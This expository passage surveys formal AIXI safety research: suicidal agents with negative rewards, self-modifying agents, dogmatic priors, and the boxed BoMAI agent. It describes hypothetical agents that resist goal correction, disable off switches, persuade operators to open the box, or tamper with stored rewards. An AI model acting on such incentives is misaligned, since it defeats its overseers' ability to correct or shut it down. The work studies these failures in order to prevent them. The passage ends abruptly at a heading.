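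Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire, a safeguard that stops an agent when it becomes too capable. Other tripwires require designers to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent agent may find a way around it. An agent with negative rewards needs no such condition, because once it was competent enough to destroy itself, it would prefer doing so to improving itself further.

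They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that a reasonably safe way for it to die is hard to design. For example, if the cleaning robot's owners switch it off only when the floor is dirty, negative rewards give it a reason to leave the floor dirty. If the owners respond faster to greater damage, it also has a reason to cause more damage.

### What survivors come to believe

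The two theorems assume an agent that knows which actions are lethal. AIXI has to learn this, but it cannot learn from its own death. In a safe environment, where the probabilities of the next percepts always add up to 1, its estimate of the risk of death correctly tends to zero. Martin and colleagues prove that the estimate also tends to zero in dangerous environments, along the path AIXI takes.

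For any risky environment $\mu$, Martin and colleagues construct a safe twin, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, by rescaling the probabilities of the next percepts so they add to 1. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, for example, become 2/3 and 1/3. The twin gives every percept at least as high a probability as the risky environment does, so updating by Bayes' rule can never move the odds towards the risky environment. Only death would count as evidence of danger, and a dead agent does not update its beliefs. They describe this as an observation selection effect.

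Suppose the risky environment kills the agent with probability 10% at each step, and the agent starts with equal belief in that environment and its twin. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9. After 20 steps its belief in the risky environment is

$$\frac{0.9^{20}}{1 + 0.9^{20}} \approx 0.11 .$$

The agent now estimates the risk at the next step as 1.1%, even if the true risk is still 10%. Only about 12% of agents in the risky environment survive 20 steps, but all the survivors make this estimate.

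The proof that AIXI's estimate tends to zero applies Solomonoff's error bound to the safe twin. Because the total error is finite, the error per step shrinks to zero, so the mixture's predictions converge to the twin's. The argument requires the twin to be in the class, and the universal class contains it for every computable $\mu$.

Such misplaced confidence reduces what an agent would give up for protection. Suppose the agent in the example earns 0.6 per step with a discount factor of 0.9, and must decide once whether to give up some of that reward for permanent protection from the 10% risk. If it knew the risk was real, its expected discounted reward without protection would be about 2.8, and it would give up as much as 0.32 per step. If it considered the two environments equally likely, it would give up at most 0.16. After surviving 20 steps, it would give up only 0.03. An agent with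 a strong interest in survival may therefore collect few resources to guard against a danger it has so far escaped by luck.

Surviving does not necessarily weaken an agent's belief in a danger it has never tried. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can take a safe action or jump off a cliff. In one environment the jump is fatal, and in an otherwise identical one it is harmless. If AIXI receives positive rewards and expects the jump to be fatal, it never jumps. Both environments then produce the same percepts, so its belief in the danger is the same after 20 million steps as after 20. It can become certain that it will not die while still believing that jumping would kill it.

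An AIXI with negative rewards would jump. If it survived, it would discard the environments in which the jump was certainly fatal and then try the action that seemed next most likely to kill it. Using negative rewards as a tripwire for a learning agent could therefore lead to a series of dangerous experiments.

### Other readings of the missing probability

These results depend on reading missing probability as death. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers a similarly literal reading, in which a semimeasure describes a random sequence that may end because the machine printing it halts. Wyeth and Hutter call the death reading mainstream, but they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program may stop predicting because it is a poor program, which may have nothing to do with the agent's survival.

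One alternative they discuss is to treat the missing probability as a defect and repair it by normalisation, which roughly means ignoring programs that make no prediction and rescaling the rest. Another is to treat it as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over the possible futures, so it has a set of probability distributions instead of one.

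An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for choosing between actions. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities do not add up to 1. For the semimeasures they consider, it equals the lowest expected value under any distribution in the set, so an agent that maximises it plans for the worst case.

They illustrate the problem with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that no percept arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. On the death reading, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet value of action 2 is higher than this, because 0 is not a possible reward in this environment. The worst that can follow a missing percept is a reward of 1 at every step. If $W$ is the worst-case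 value of always taking action 2, then

$$W = \tfrac12\big(\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 W\big) + \tfrac12 \cdot 1, \qquad \text{so } W = \tfrac43 .$$

| Reading of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Ignorance, with the worst case assumed | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Defect, removed by normalisation | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |

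When rewards can be negative, the choice of reading can decide whether the agent avoids death. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst case and death have the same value, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then gives the standard value function. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst case is a reward of −1 at every step, which has a value of −10 at a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that values its life at −4 would then avoid a lethal action on the worst-case reading but choose it on the death reading. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any choice on the worst-case reading, because the value of the worst case shifts by the same amount as all the others. The agent is therefore suicidal only if rewards are negative and the death reading is used.

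Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and caution that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. They generalise AIXI so that its utility function can score entire histories, including those that end. Under the death reading, a designer then has to decide how good each ending is, instead of leaving this to the reward scale. In the example where life is worth 6, a designer could make the agent indifferent to death by scoring every ending as if it brought another 6 units from that point on.

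Switching the agent off doesn't necessarily produce missing probability. A program that simulates the agent's world might print blank percepts with a reward of 0 while the machine is off. Another might wait until somebody restarts the machine and then print the next percept, so the agent would notice no interruption. How AIXI treats the off switch depends on which of these programs fit its history and how much weight they have.

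### Agents that can rewrite their goals

If an agent can also change its own program, it needs a way to value futures in which it has a different goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would protect their goals, because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. Everitt and colleagues formalised this argument in 2016 and found cases in which it fails.

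In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. An agent leaves itself unchanged by selecting the one it already has. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's abilities by letting it make any modification at any step. If an agent does not misuse this ability, a less capable agent with fewer opportunities to modify itself should be safe too.

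Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it submits the command depends on which of three value functions its designers gave it. In the table, the discount factor is 0.9, and ordinary play scores 0.5 per step by the original utility function. If the agent rewrites its goal, it makes one more good move and then plays arbitrarily. Arbitrary play scores 0.1 per step by the original utility function.

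| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Either, with the same result | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will actually have | 5 | 1.4 |

**The hedonistic agent** rewrites its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in any environment, it is optimal for this agent to always select the utility function that returns 1. They distinguish this from wireheading because the agent changes its goal, not its percepts.

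They say that in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility and might be hard to stop. In a more benign case, it would not mind being shut down. They do not work out the conditions for each case, but the value of death again seems to matter. The agent loses 10 units by being off if steps after shutdown score 0, but loses nothing if its utility function also scores those steps as 1.

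The ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself because it assumes it will keep acting as it does now. It might rewrite its goal by accident or damage itself physically, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer. Everitt and colleagues note that agents are typically ignorant in this sense when their design assumes that actions never affect the agent itself, as AIXI's does.

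The realistic agent keeps its goal because it foresees that a future self with a different goal would choose worse actions, judged by its current goal. If its first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every later policy it adopts provably also chooses optimal actions by the original utility function, on all histories its own behaviour produces.

The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor policy that would choose a worse action after some percept. Because the agent gives every percept a positive probability, adopting this successor would yield lower expected utility than keeping its original policy. An optimal agent therefore does not adopt it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

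Hibbard had proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but Everitt and colleagues say this is true even of ignorant agents. Their own theorem covers all optimal policies of a realistic agent. These policies may still make harmless modifications, such as switching to faster code that chooses equally good moves, and the theorem holds even if designers do not punish self-modification.

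### What the realistic agent still does

Neither the theorem nor current-RF optimization covers tricks such as putting paper over the camera in Cohen's example. Everitt and colleagues point out that the chess agent could still alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's modifications affect its percepts only through its later actions. Like Hibbard's earlier proof, it therefore does not rule out the agent accepting the simpleton gambit.

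Many learning methods also fail to meet the theorem's conditions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three conditions. The agent must use a model of the world and judge future events by its current utility function. It must also predict how a modification would change its later policy, and its reward function must not endorse modifications.

Model-free agents, which learn the value of actions without predicting their consequences, do not meet the first condition. Off-policy agents, which learn about one policy while following another, do not meet the second. According to the review, the third may not hold when an agent has learned its reward function instead of receiving it from its designers.

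*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) objects that the theorem assumes a perfect maximiser. It finds that self-modification can cause an exponential loss of alignment in agents that make suboptimal decisions, but that inaccurate knowledge does not have this effect. For example, if each rewrite kept 95% of the previous version's performance on the original goal, only 36% would remain after 20 rewrites. An agent that makes suboptimal decisions might therefore lose its goal even if it values the future in the way the theorem requires.

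Where the theorem does apply, Everitt and colleagues say that a different problem arises, because a realistic agent will resist corrections to a badly specified goal. Suppose the owners of the chess agent decide that it should let beginners win, which would score only 0.2 per step by its original utility function. This would reduce the value of the agent's future from 5 to 2, so the agent would give up as much as 3 units of utility to prevent the change. Likewise, an agent meant to learn its goal gradually may modify itself to stop learning, and one required to explore by trying apparently inferior actions may remove that requirement.

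Such an agent preserves its goal and not necessarily itself. If its owners offered to replace it with a machine that would pursue the same goal more successfully, it would have no reason to object. Its interest in survival comes from the belief that nobody else would pursue the goal as successfully.

### A prior that forbids deviation

Even with the reward scale and value function fixed, AIXI's behaviour depends on the universal Turing machine that defines its prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct, for any computable policy $\pi$, a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow $\pi$ as long as it expects more than some small value from doing so. Under this prior, deviating from $\pi$ probably leads to "hell", an environment where the reward is always 0.

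The construction begins with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. A new environment $\nu$ behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, and becomes hell at the first deviation. The dogmatic mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

It still gives positive weight to every environment in the class, so it qualifies as a universal mixture. The proof then takes four steps:

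- While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every percept the same probability. Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged, and belief in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$.
- Following $\pi$ has the same value under $\nu$ as under $\xi$, so it also has this value under $\xi'$.
- Deviating is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$. Under $\xi'$ it is therefore worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.
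- As long as $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$, its next action is the only optimal one.

Suppose $\pi$ is the policy of doing nothing, which yields a reward of 0.3 per step, and $\varepsilon$ is 1/19. The agent believes with probability 0.95 that any other action leads to hell, and otherwise expects a reward of 1 per step. On a scale from 0 to 1, deviating has an expected value of 0.05 and doing nothing has a value of 0.3, so the agent does nothing. No percept in the next million steps changes its belief in hell. In the actual world, moving might yield 1 per step, but the agent would never find out. It would move only if its belief in hell fell below 0.7 or the value of doing nothing fell below 0.05.

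The dogma can be any computable policy, including one that leaves the off switch alone, but such a dogma would be an unreliable safeguard. Suppose the owners are about to press the switch, so the agent gives itself only a 1% chance of continuing to earn 0.3 per step. Complying is then worth 0.003, while resisting is worth 0.05 if it would succeed in the ordinary environments. The agent resists when its owners most need it to comply, because it expects almost no reward from complying.

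Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adapts the proof to classes that do not contain the mixture itself. For each environment, it adds a version that behaves identically while the agent follows the chosen policy but turns into hell if the agent deviates, and it gives this version much more weight. The results also do not depend on how one interprets missing probability. Leike and Hutter regard semimeasures here as mainly a technical device.

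A second construction, the indifference prior, makes an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps indifferent between all its actions. Leike and Hutter alter the universal machine so that every program starts with $m$ extra bits, which scramble the agent's actions before the rest of the program reads them. With two actions and three steps, there are eight equally weighted scrambles, which together turn any plan into each of the eight possible action sequences exactly once. Every plan therefore leads to the same mixture of futures, so whether the agent protects itself depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

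These constructions also affect claims about AIXI's intelligence. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its average value over all environments, weighted by the universal prior. Leike and Hutter prove that a suitable choice of machine gives the policy "do nothing" very nearly the highest score, and that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when measured with another machine. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

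These results don't apply to some agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* mentions agents that learn in ergodic MDPs, where no action permanently closes off any state. If such an agent also looks further ahead as time passes, it eventually acts optimally. A class of these environments contains no permanent hell, so no prior over the class can lead the agent to expect that an action will trap it in one. The universal class does contain permanent hells, as does any realistic description of a world with irreversible accidents.

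### What would make a prior natural

Defenders of AIXI can reply that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* itself says that researchers should consider both of its machines unnatural. On an ordinary machine, a program that runs a world and also punishes one agent forever for moving needs more instructions than one that only runs the world. If the extra instructions took 30 bits, the odds of hell would be about 1 to a billion instead of 19 to 1, and the agent would hardly take the threat into account.

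This is a good reply to arbitrary threats. But it requires some way to say which machines are ordinary, and the formal attempts have not succeeded. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do this without favouring any machine at the start. He looked for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, with shorter translation programs more probable, but no such distribution exists.

Another test requires that a machine and a reference machine can each run the other's programs with only a short translation program. The dogmatic machine does well in one direction. By the bounds in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, it can run the original machine's programs with $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ extra bits, which is 5 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 1/19. In the other direction, the bound adds up the description lengths of the original machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$.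 Doing nothing is a simple policy and 1/19 is a simple number, so this total may be small too. The test also assumes that people have already agreed on the reference machine.

A third possibility is a symmetric prior. Leike and Hutter mention priors that treat rewards and their opposites alike, so that an agent acting at random gets an intelligence score of 1/2. The environment that punishes any movement would then have an equally weighted counterpart that rewards movement with 1 forever. In the example, the belief of 0.95 would split evenly between this heaven and hell, and moving would be worth 0.475 + 0.05 = 0.525. The agent would give up a passive life worth 0.3 but keep one worth 0.6, so symmetry weakens this dogma without guaranteeing that the agent explores.

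According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers who study prediction usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, because the field's theorems hold for every universal machine. AIXI's growing belief in its own safety also holds for every universal machine, since changing the machine only changes the size of the error bound. But whether AIXI would disable its off switch depends on the machine, because one that gives AIXI a dogmatic prior can reverse the result.

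*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that the predictions of different universal priors converge as data accumulate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) likewise argues that the choice of prior matters only for short sequences, and that people can reduce its effect further by first giving the predictor their existing knowledge, which at the extreme would mean all of science.

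These replies work for a predictor that sees the same sequence whatever it does. The passive agent can collect data forever without seeing what happens when it moves. Reading all of science would not help it under the dogmatic prior, since any given book has the same probability under $\nu$ as under $\xi$ for as long as the agent sits still.

Under a less contrived prior, reading could help a great deal, because reports of similar machines that moved and were unharmed would be evidence about what would happen to this one. To lower its belief in hell from 0.95 to below 0.7, the agent would need evidence that is about eight times as likely if moving is harmless as if moving leads to hell.

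*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that researchers agree on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people make because they expect others to make it too. An agent's background knowledge would then be a separate input, and its influence would appear explicitly in the error bounds. If the machine gives short addresses to the basic tools used in the proofs, the exact choice of machine should matter little. The proposal would make a dogma easier to find, because a designer would have to write it into the background knowledge, but it leaves open what that knowledge should contain.

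*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) suggests using the physical universe as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. It also reports that Solomonoff found an objective machine and rejected it because it contained no prior information, which he considered necessary. His objection is especially important for an agent that can die. A predictor that starts with a poor prior makes some extra errors and recovers, but an agent that starts with no information about cliffs may jump off one and die before it can learn to avoid them.

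## An agent designed to lose interest in outside power

A dogmatic prior restrains AIXI by making it expect disaster, but this fails once the agent expects too little reward from obeying. A designer could instead ensure that power over the outside world doesn't affect the rewards the agent is trying to get. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe such an agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. They know of no earlier algorithm for general intelligence that provably stops seeking arbitrary power in the long run. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, revise the agent's prior and add two variants of the design.

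### A room, an operator and a door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Its actions are texts of limited length that appear on a screen. After each one, the operator types back a text and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of these steps, and BoMAI is myopic, meaning it maximises only the reward of the current episode.

The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button. Before the door opens, the computer ends the episode and enters a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

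Suppose an episode has ten steps and the task gives a reward of 0.8 per step, for a total of 8 if BoMAI finishes it. After four steps, BoMAI could instead persuade the operator to leave and arrange for the computer to give a reward of 1 per step in every later episode.

| Plan | This episode | Next 1,000 episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the task, now and later | 8 | 8,000 | 8,008 |
| Get the door opened after four steps | 3.2 | 10,000 | 10,003.2 |

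An agent that counts every episode gets the door opened. BoMAI compares 8 with 3.2 and finishes the task.

The lost reward is only part of the safeguard. The operator will leave at the end of the episode anyway, so BoMAI might be able to slip an instruction into its last message without losing any reward. It would also gain nothing, because the operator could act on the instruction only after the episode's rewards were fixed. BoMAI would therefore be indifferent to including the instruction, and it breaks ties arbitrarily. The design removes the incentive to seek outside power but doesn't add one to avoid it. If writing the instruction lowered the reward by even 0.01, BoMAI would leave it out.

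Tying the horizon to the door also works better than setting a short time limit. An agent that counts only the next hour's rewards could still do a great deal in that hour with an internet connection, whereas BoMAI's horizon ends before its actions can have any effect outside. This requires a room that lets no information out while the door is closed, and Cohen and colleagues propose a design that they think a large company or a nation could afford. The operator is there to judge tasks that nobody knows how to score with a program, such as constructing a good argument, and not as a safety measure.

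### Planning on one model and asking a mentor

Like AIXI, BoMAI starts with a very large class of environments as its hypotheses, called models here, and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. AIXI then averages over all the models, whereas BoMAI picks the most probable one at the start of each episode and plans as if it were true.

This can lead BoMAI to choose a worse plan while it is still uncertain. Suppose three models have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. One plan earns a reward of 8 under the first model and 1 under the other two, and a second plan earns 6 under all three. The weighted average is 3.8 for the first plan and 6 for the second. BoMAI chooses the first plan because it uses only the model with the largest weight.

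Relying on one model also has a safety advantage. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.001 to a model in which sending the operator an instruction would raise the episode's reward from 8 to 10, while under the other models the instruction does not change the reward. An agent that averages over its models expects to gain 0.002 and sends the instruction. BoMAI ignores this model unless it becomes the most probable one.

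In some episodes, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions for BoMAI. BoMAI learns from these episodes how the world responds and how the mentor behaves. The probability that the mentor takes over in episode $i$ is

$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \mathrm{IG}_i\},$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the information BoMAI expects to gain if the mentor runs the episode, and $\eta$ is a positive constant that the designer sets. If the episode would settle which of two equally probable models is right, the expected gain is 1 bit. If BoMAI is already 99% sure of one of them, the expected gain is about 0.08 bits. With $\eta = 1$, the mentor takes over for certain in the first case and with a probability of 8% in the second.

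Cohen (2019) explains in the online discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that he used a person because the automatic methods he had considered would make the agent insatiably curious. Such an agent would have to try killing everyone to check whether doing so brought high reward.

### What BoMAI provably learns

The results about BoMAI's abilities assume that the true environment $\mu$ and the mentor's policy $\pi^h$ are among the hypotheses it considers, each with a positive prior weight. They also assume that the prior has finite entropy, which means that BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. Theorem 1 limits how much BoMAI explores:

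$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} p_i^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)\,w(\pi^h)} \;<\; \infty .$$

Here $w$ stands for the prior weights and $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ for their entropy. The proof has three steps:

- The mentor runs episode $i$ with probability $p_i$, so BoMAI's expected gain from the episode is at least $p_i \cdot \mathrm{IG}_i$, which is at least $p_i^2/\eta$.
- The information that BoMAI can expect to gain over its whole life cannot exceed the uncertainty it started with.
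- BoMAI's expectations may be wrong, but the truth has a weight of $w(\mu)\,w(\pi^h)$ in them. Dividing by this weight gives a bound that holds in the actual world.

A finite bound can still be enormous. With $\eta = 1$, an entropy of 20 bits and a combined weight of $2^{-30}$ for the truth, the bound is about 21 billion. The theorem then allows an expected 2.1 trillion episodes in which the mentor takes over with a probability of at least 10%. It also doesn't guarantee that the mentor will ever stop being needed. If $p_i$ were $1/i$, the squares would add up to only about 1.64, but the mentor would keep taking over occasionally, with about 14 mentor episodes expected in the first million.

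Theorem 4 compares BoMAI's expected reward in an episode, $V^{B}_{\mu}$, with what the mentor would earn from the same starting point:

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\; \big[V^{B}_{\mu}(h_{<i}) - V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<i})\big] \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

For any margin, however small, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. This follows from two theorems showing that the most probable model's predictions converge to the true probabilities, both for BoMAI's own plan and for what would happen if the mentor took over. Suppose that, late in the run, the model's estimate of each plan's value is off by at most 0.1. BoMAI's plan has an estimated value at least as high as the mentor's, so its true value can be at most 0.2 lower.

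The theorem compares BoMAI with a mentor who starts from the situation BoMAI's history has produced. If bad advice in earlier episodes has damaged the world and lowered the rewards available, the mentor faces the same damage.

Cohen and colleagues speculate that BoMAI would greatly outperform people, because nobody learns everything they could from what they observe. If the operator supplied enough data about cancer, BoMAI could propose original research even if the mentor was not particularly good at cancer research.

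### Why a locked room is not enough

The facts about the room help only if BoMAI's model includes them, because an agent acts on what it believes. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly and has to learn what its rewards depend on. Cohen and colleagues point out that somebody could later change the rewards of a finished episode, which are stored as numbers in a computer's memory. More data may not remove this difficulty.

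Two models therefore fit the same history, one in which BoMAI's reward is what the operator enters and one in which it is what the computer's memory later holds. They make identical predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, much like the box and camera hypotheses of 2022.

The memory model would undo the protection that the door provides, because it would give BoMAI a reason to care about what people do outside after the episode ends. Suppose BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after four steps and start a process that changes every stored reward for the episode to 1. This plan earns 3.2 if the reward is what the operator entered, but 10 if it is what the memory later holds, which is more than the 8 for finishing the task. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that a reassuring diagram of cause and effect does not guarantee that an agent in that situation behaves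 well.

### A prior that penalises memory

Their solution is to favour models in which the outside world does not change during an episode. To do this, they represent each model with a different kind of Turing machine, one that alternates between two phases.

| | During an episode | Between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Reads BoMAI's actions | Yes | No |
| Prints observations and rewards | Yes | No |
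| Working memory | A tape of $\ell$ cells | The same tape and an unlimited one |

A model needs the short tape to track the room while BoMAI and the operator exchange messages. It can put off computing what the operator does at home until the episode is over, when its memory is unlimited. But a model in which the present episode's reward depends on later events outside must compute those events before it prints the reward, using only the short tape.

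The prior weight of a model is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, so each additional cell multiplies the weight by $\beta$. Suppose a model of the room needs 1,000 cells, and a model that also represents tampering with the memory needs 1,010. The penalty favours the first model by 1,024 to 1 if $\beta = 1/2$, and by 10 billion to 1 if $\beta = 1/10$.

A machine can also store information in its internal states, such as "waiting for the second digit". In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues therefore measure the space of a model as $\ell + \log_2 S$, where $S$ is the number of states. Doubling the number of states counts as much as adding one cell.

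### The safety theorem

A model is a program that prints numbers, so calling it safe requires a way to compare it with the real world. Cohen and colleagues look for a feature of the world whose values have the same probabilities as the model's rewards, whatever actions BoMAI takes. One such feature might be "the number the operator enters". A model is benign if it matches a feature that does not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the same episode. An agent that plans with a benign model has no incentive to influence the outside world.

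The theorem rests on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that, for a small enough margin $\varepsilon$, every non-benign model whose predictions of everything that will happen under BoMAI's actual behaviour are accurate to within $\varepsilon$ uses more space than the true model $\mu$. The idea is that a model of the room and the outside world needs more memory than a model of the room alone.

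Lemma 1 (Lemma 4 in the 2021 version) shows that a severe penalty probably excludes the larger models in the end. If $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the most probable model at the start of episode $i$, then

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\ \inf_{\pi}\ P^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \mathrm{Space}(\hat\nu^{(i)}) \le \mathrm{Space}(\mu)\big] = 1 .$$

To prove it, Cohen and colleagues combine all the models larger than $\mu$ into a single rival model. The rival can overtake $\mu$ only if it predicts the history better by a large enough factor. An earlier result of Hutter's implies that the rival has at most a $1/c$ chance of being better by a factor of $c$ infinitely often. If the prior gives $\mu$ more than 1,000 times the weight of the rival, larger models therefore have at most a 0.1% chance of ranking first infinitely often. The designer can make the ratio of weights as large as they like by lowering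 $\beta$.

Theorem 5 states that, as $\beta$ tends to zero, the probability that the most probable model is benign from some episode onwards tends to 1. The proof is by contradiction:

- With probability 1, there comes an episode after which the most probable model is always accurate to within $\varepsilon$.
- By the assumption, any model that accurate which is not benign uses more space than $\mu$.
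- By the lemma, there also probably comes an episode after which the most probable model uses no more space than $\mu$.
- After the later of the two episodes, a most probable model that was not benign would have to use more space than $\mu$ and also no more space than $\mu$. So it must be benign.

### How severe the penalty must be, and when it works

The theorem guarantees that BoMAI eventually becomes unambitious, but it does not bound how many episodes this takes or give the operators a way to check whether it has happened. For any particular $\beta$, there may also be some chance that it never happens.

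Nobody can calculate how small $\beta$ has to be, because it depends on the true program for the world, which nobody knows. Suppose a model's weight is $\beta^\ell$ multiplied by a fixed share for its machine. If the true machine's share is $2^{-100}$, then $\beta$ must be about $2^{-110}$ for the true model to weigh 1,000 times as much as all the larger models combined.

Choosing an extremely small $\beta$ for safety would slow learning. The bound on exploration has the true model's weight in its denominator, so the bound grows as that weight shrinks. If the true model needs 1,000 cells, the memory penalty multiplies its weight by $2^{-1{,}000}$ when $\beta$ is 1/2, and by $2^{-110{,}000}$ when $\beta$ is $2^{-110}$. The bound is only an upper limit, but it suggests that a stronger safety guarantee could require far more help from the mentor.

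Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would be safe much earlier than they can prove. It would soon learn that it gets no more reward in an episode once the door has opened, and the mentor could repeat this lesson. They expect BoMAI to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The argument is plausible for simple plans to get the door opened. It is weaker against the memory model, which also predicts low rewards after an early exit when nobody tampers with the memory, so repeating the lesson would not change the odds between the two models.

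### Evidence for the memory assumption

Cohen and colleagues test a simplified form of the assumption, namely that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They use results from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. For each of ten tasks, they take the smallest neural network among those that performed above the median. They use the width of its widest layer as a measure of memory, and the number of variables that describe the task's state as a measure of the environment's size.

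Memory generally rises with the number of variables. The task with two variables has a width of 20, the two tasks with eight have widths of 64 and 128, and the two with 24 have widths of 400 and 1,600. But a task with three variables needs a width of only 8, and one with eleven needs no more than the one with six.

Cohen and colleagues present these figures mainly as a sign that researchers can test the assumption, and do not claim to have settled it. They suggest that a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it. Acting well in an environment also differs from predicting it. The networks' widths reflect what their programmers happened to try, and may be far wider than the tasks require.

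The assumption also does not specify how much more memory an unsafe model would need. The two-phase machine allows a model to use the unlimited tape between episodes to work out which messages would lead an operator to tamper with the computer, then carry a short list of those messages into the next episode. Its extra memory would be the length of the list, perhaps a few dozen cells, rather than the size of the outside world.

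In the 2021 version, the difference could be even smaller. Going from 1,000 internal states to 1,001 adds only about 0.0014 to a model's space. For the space penalty alone to favour the smaller model by 1,000 to 1, $\beta$ would have to be about $10^{-2{,}080}$. The theorem still holds, because it concerns ever smaller values of $\beta$, but it would be little help to someone who had to choose a value.

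### Objections to an early draft

Before *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* was published, Cohen posted a draft online and offered prizes for useful comments. The draft's title used the word "benign", and its agent had a prior that penalised computing time. The published paper records the discussion and the later changes.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, showed that the original penalty would have almost no effect for an extremely long time. A model could avoid the penalty by storing a table of precomputed predictions, which would make it fast while adding little complexity. Cohen agreed that he had not noticed how bad the problem was and later replaced the prior. The new prior handles such tables better because any table that a model consults during an episode has to fit into the memory that the prior penalises.

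Christiano also questioned whether the limit theorem needed special measures against the memory model. Whenever BoMAI acts on an incentive to corrupt its memory, the memory model and the intended model predict different results. If the memory model is wrong, it loses weight, so BoMAI can act this way only finitely many times and would then be safe even without those measures. Cohen answered that he wanted a proof in which safety did not come from trying dangerous plans and seeing them fail. This is a good reason for the more complicated design, since a single attempt might cause a disaster. But Christiano replied that other faulty models could still cause trouble before the limit, and that the theorem excludes them only because it concerns the limit.

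The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for an objection about simulated aliens. A short program might describe a universe in which intelligent beings evolve and work out that somebody is using such programs to make predictions. They could predict BoMAI's observations accurately until their model was the most probable, then change their predictions to influence BoMAI's actions. Cohen conceded that he could not rule this out for the draft's prior and put the chance at perhaps one in five. He thought relying on a single model helped, because many such programs with small weights could not combine their influence. The published theorem covers this case only if the beings' model is larger than the true one or makes enough errors to lose its lead, and again only in the limit.

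Another commenter argued that BoMAI's safety would come from how easy the operator was to manipulate, because an agent that can get the maximum reward by fooling one person has no need to attempt anything harder. If the designers made the operator very hard to fool, escaping might become the easier option, and the commenter did not trust a door to hold a superintelligent system. Cohen disagreed about the source of the safety but accepted that the setup would be unsafe if the room were not secure. A manipulable operator would also be a poor safeguard because BoMAI would not solve any problem harder than manipulating the operator.

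### When a good answer would open the door

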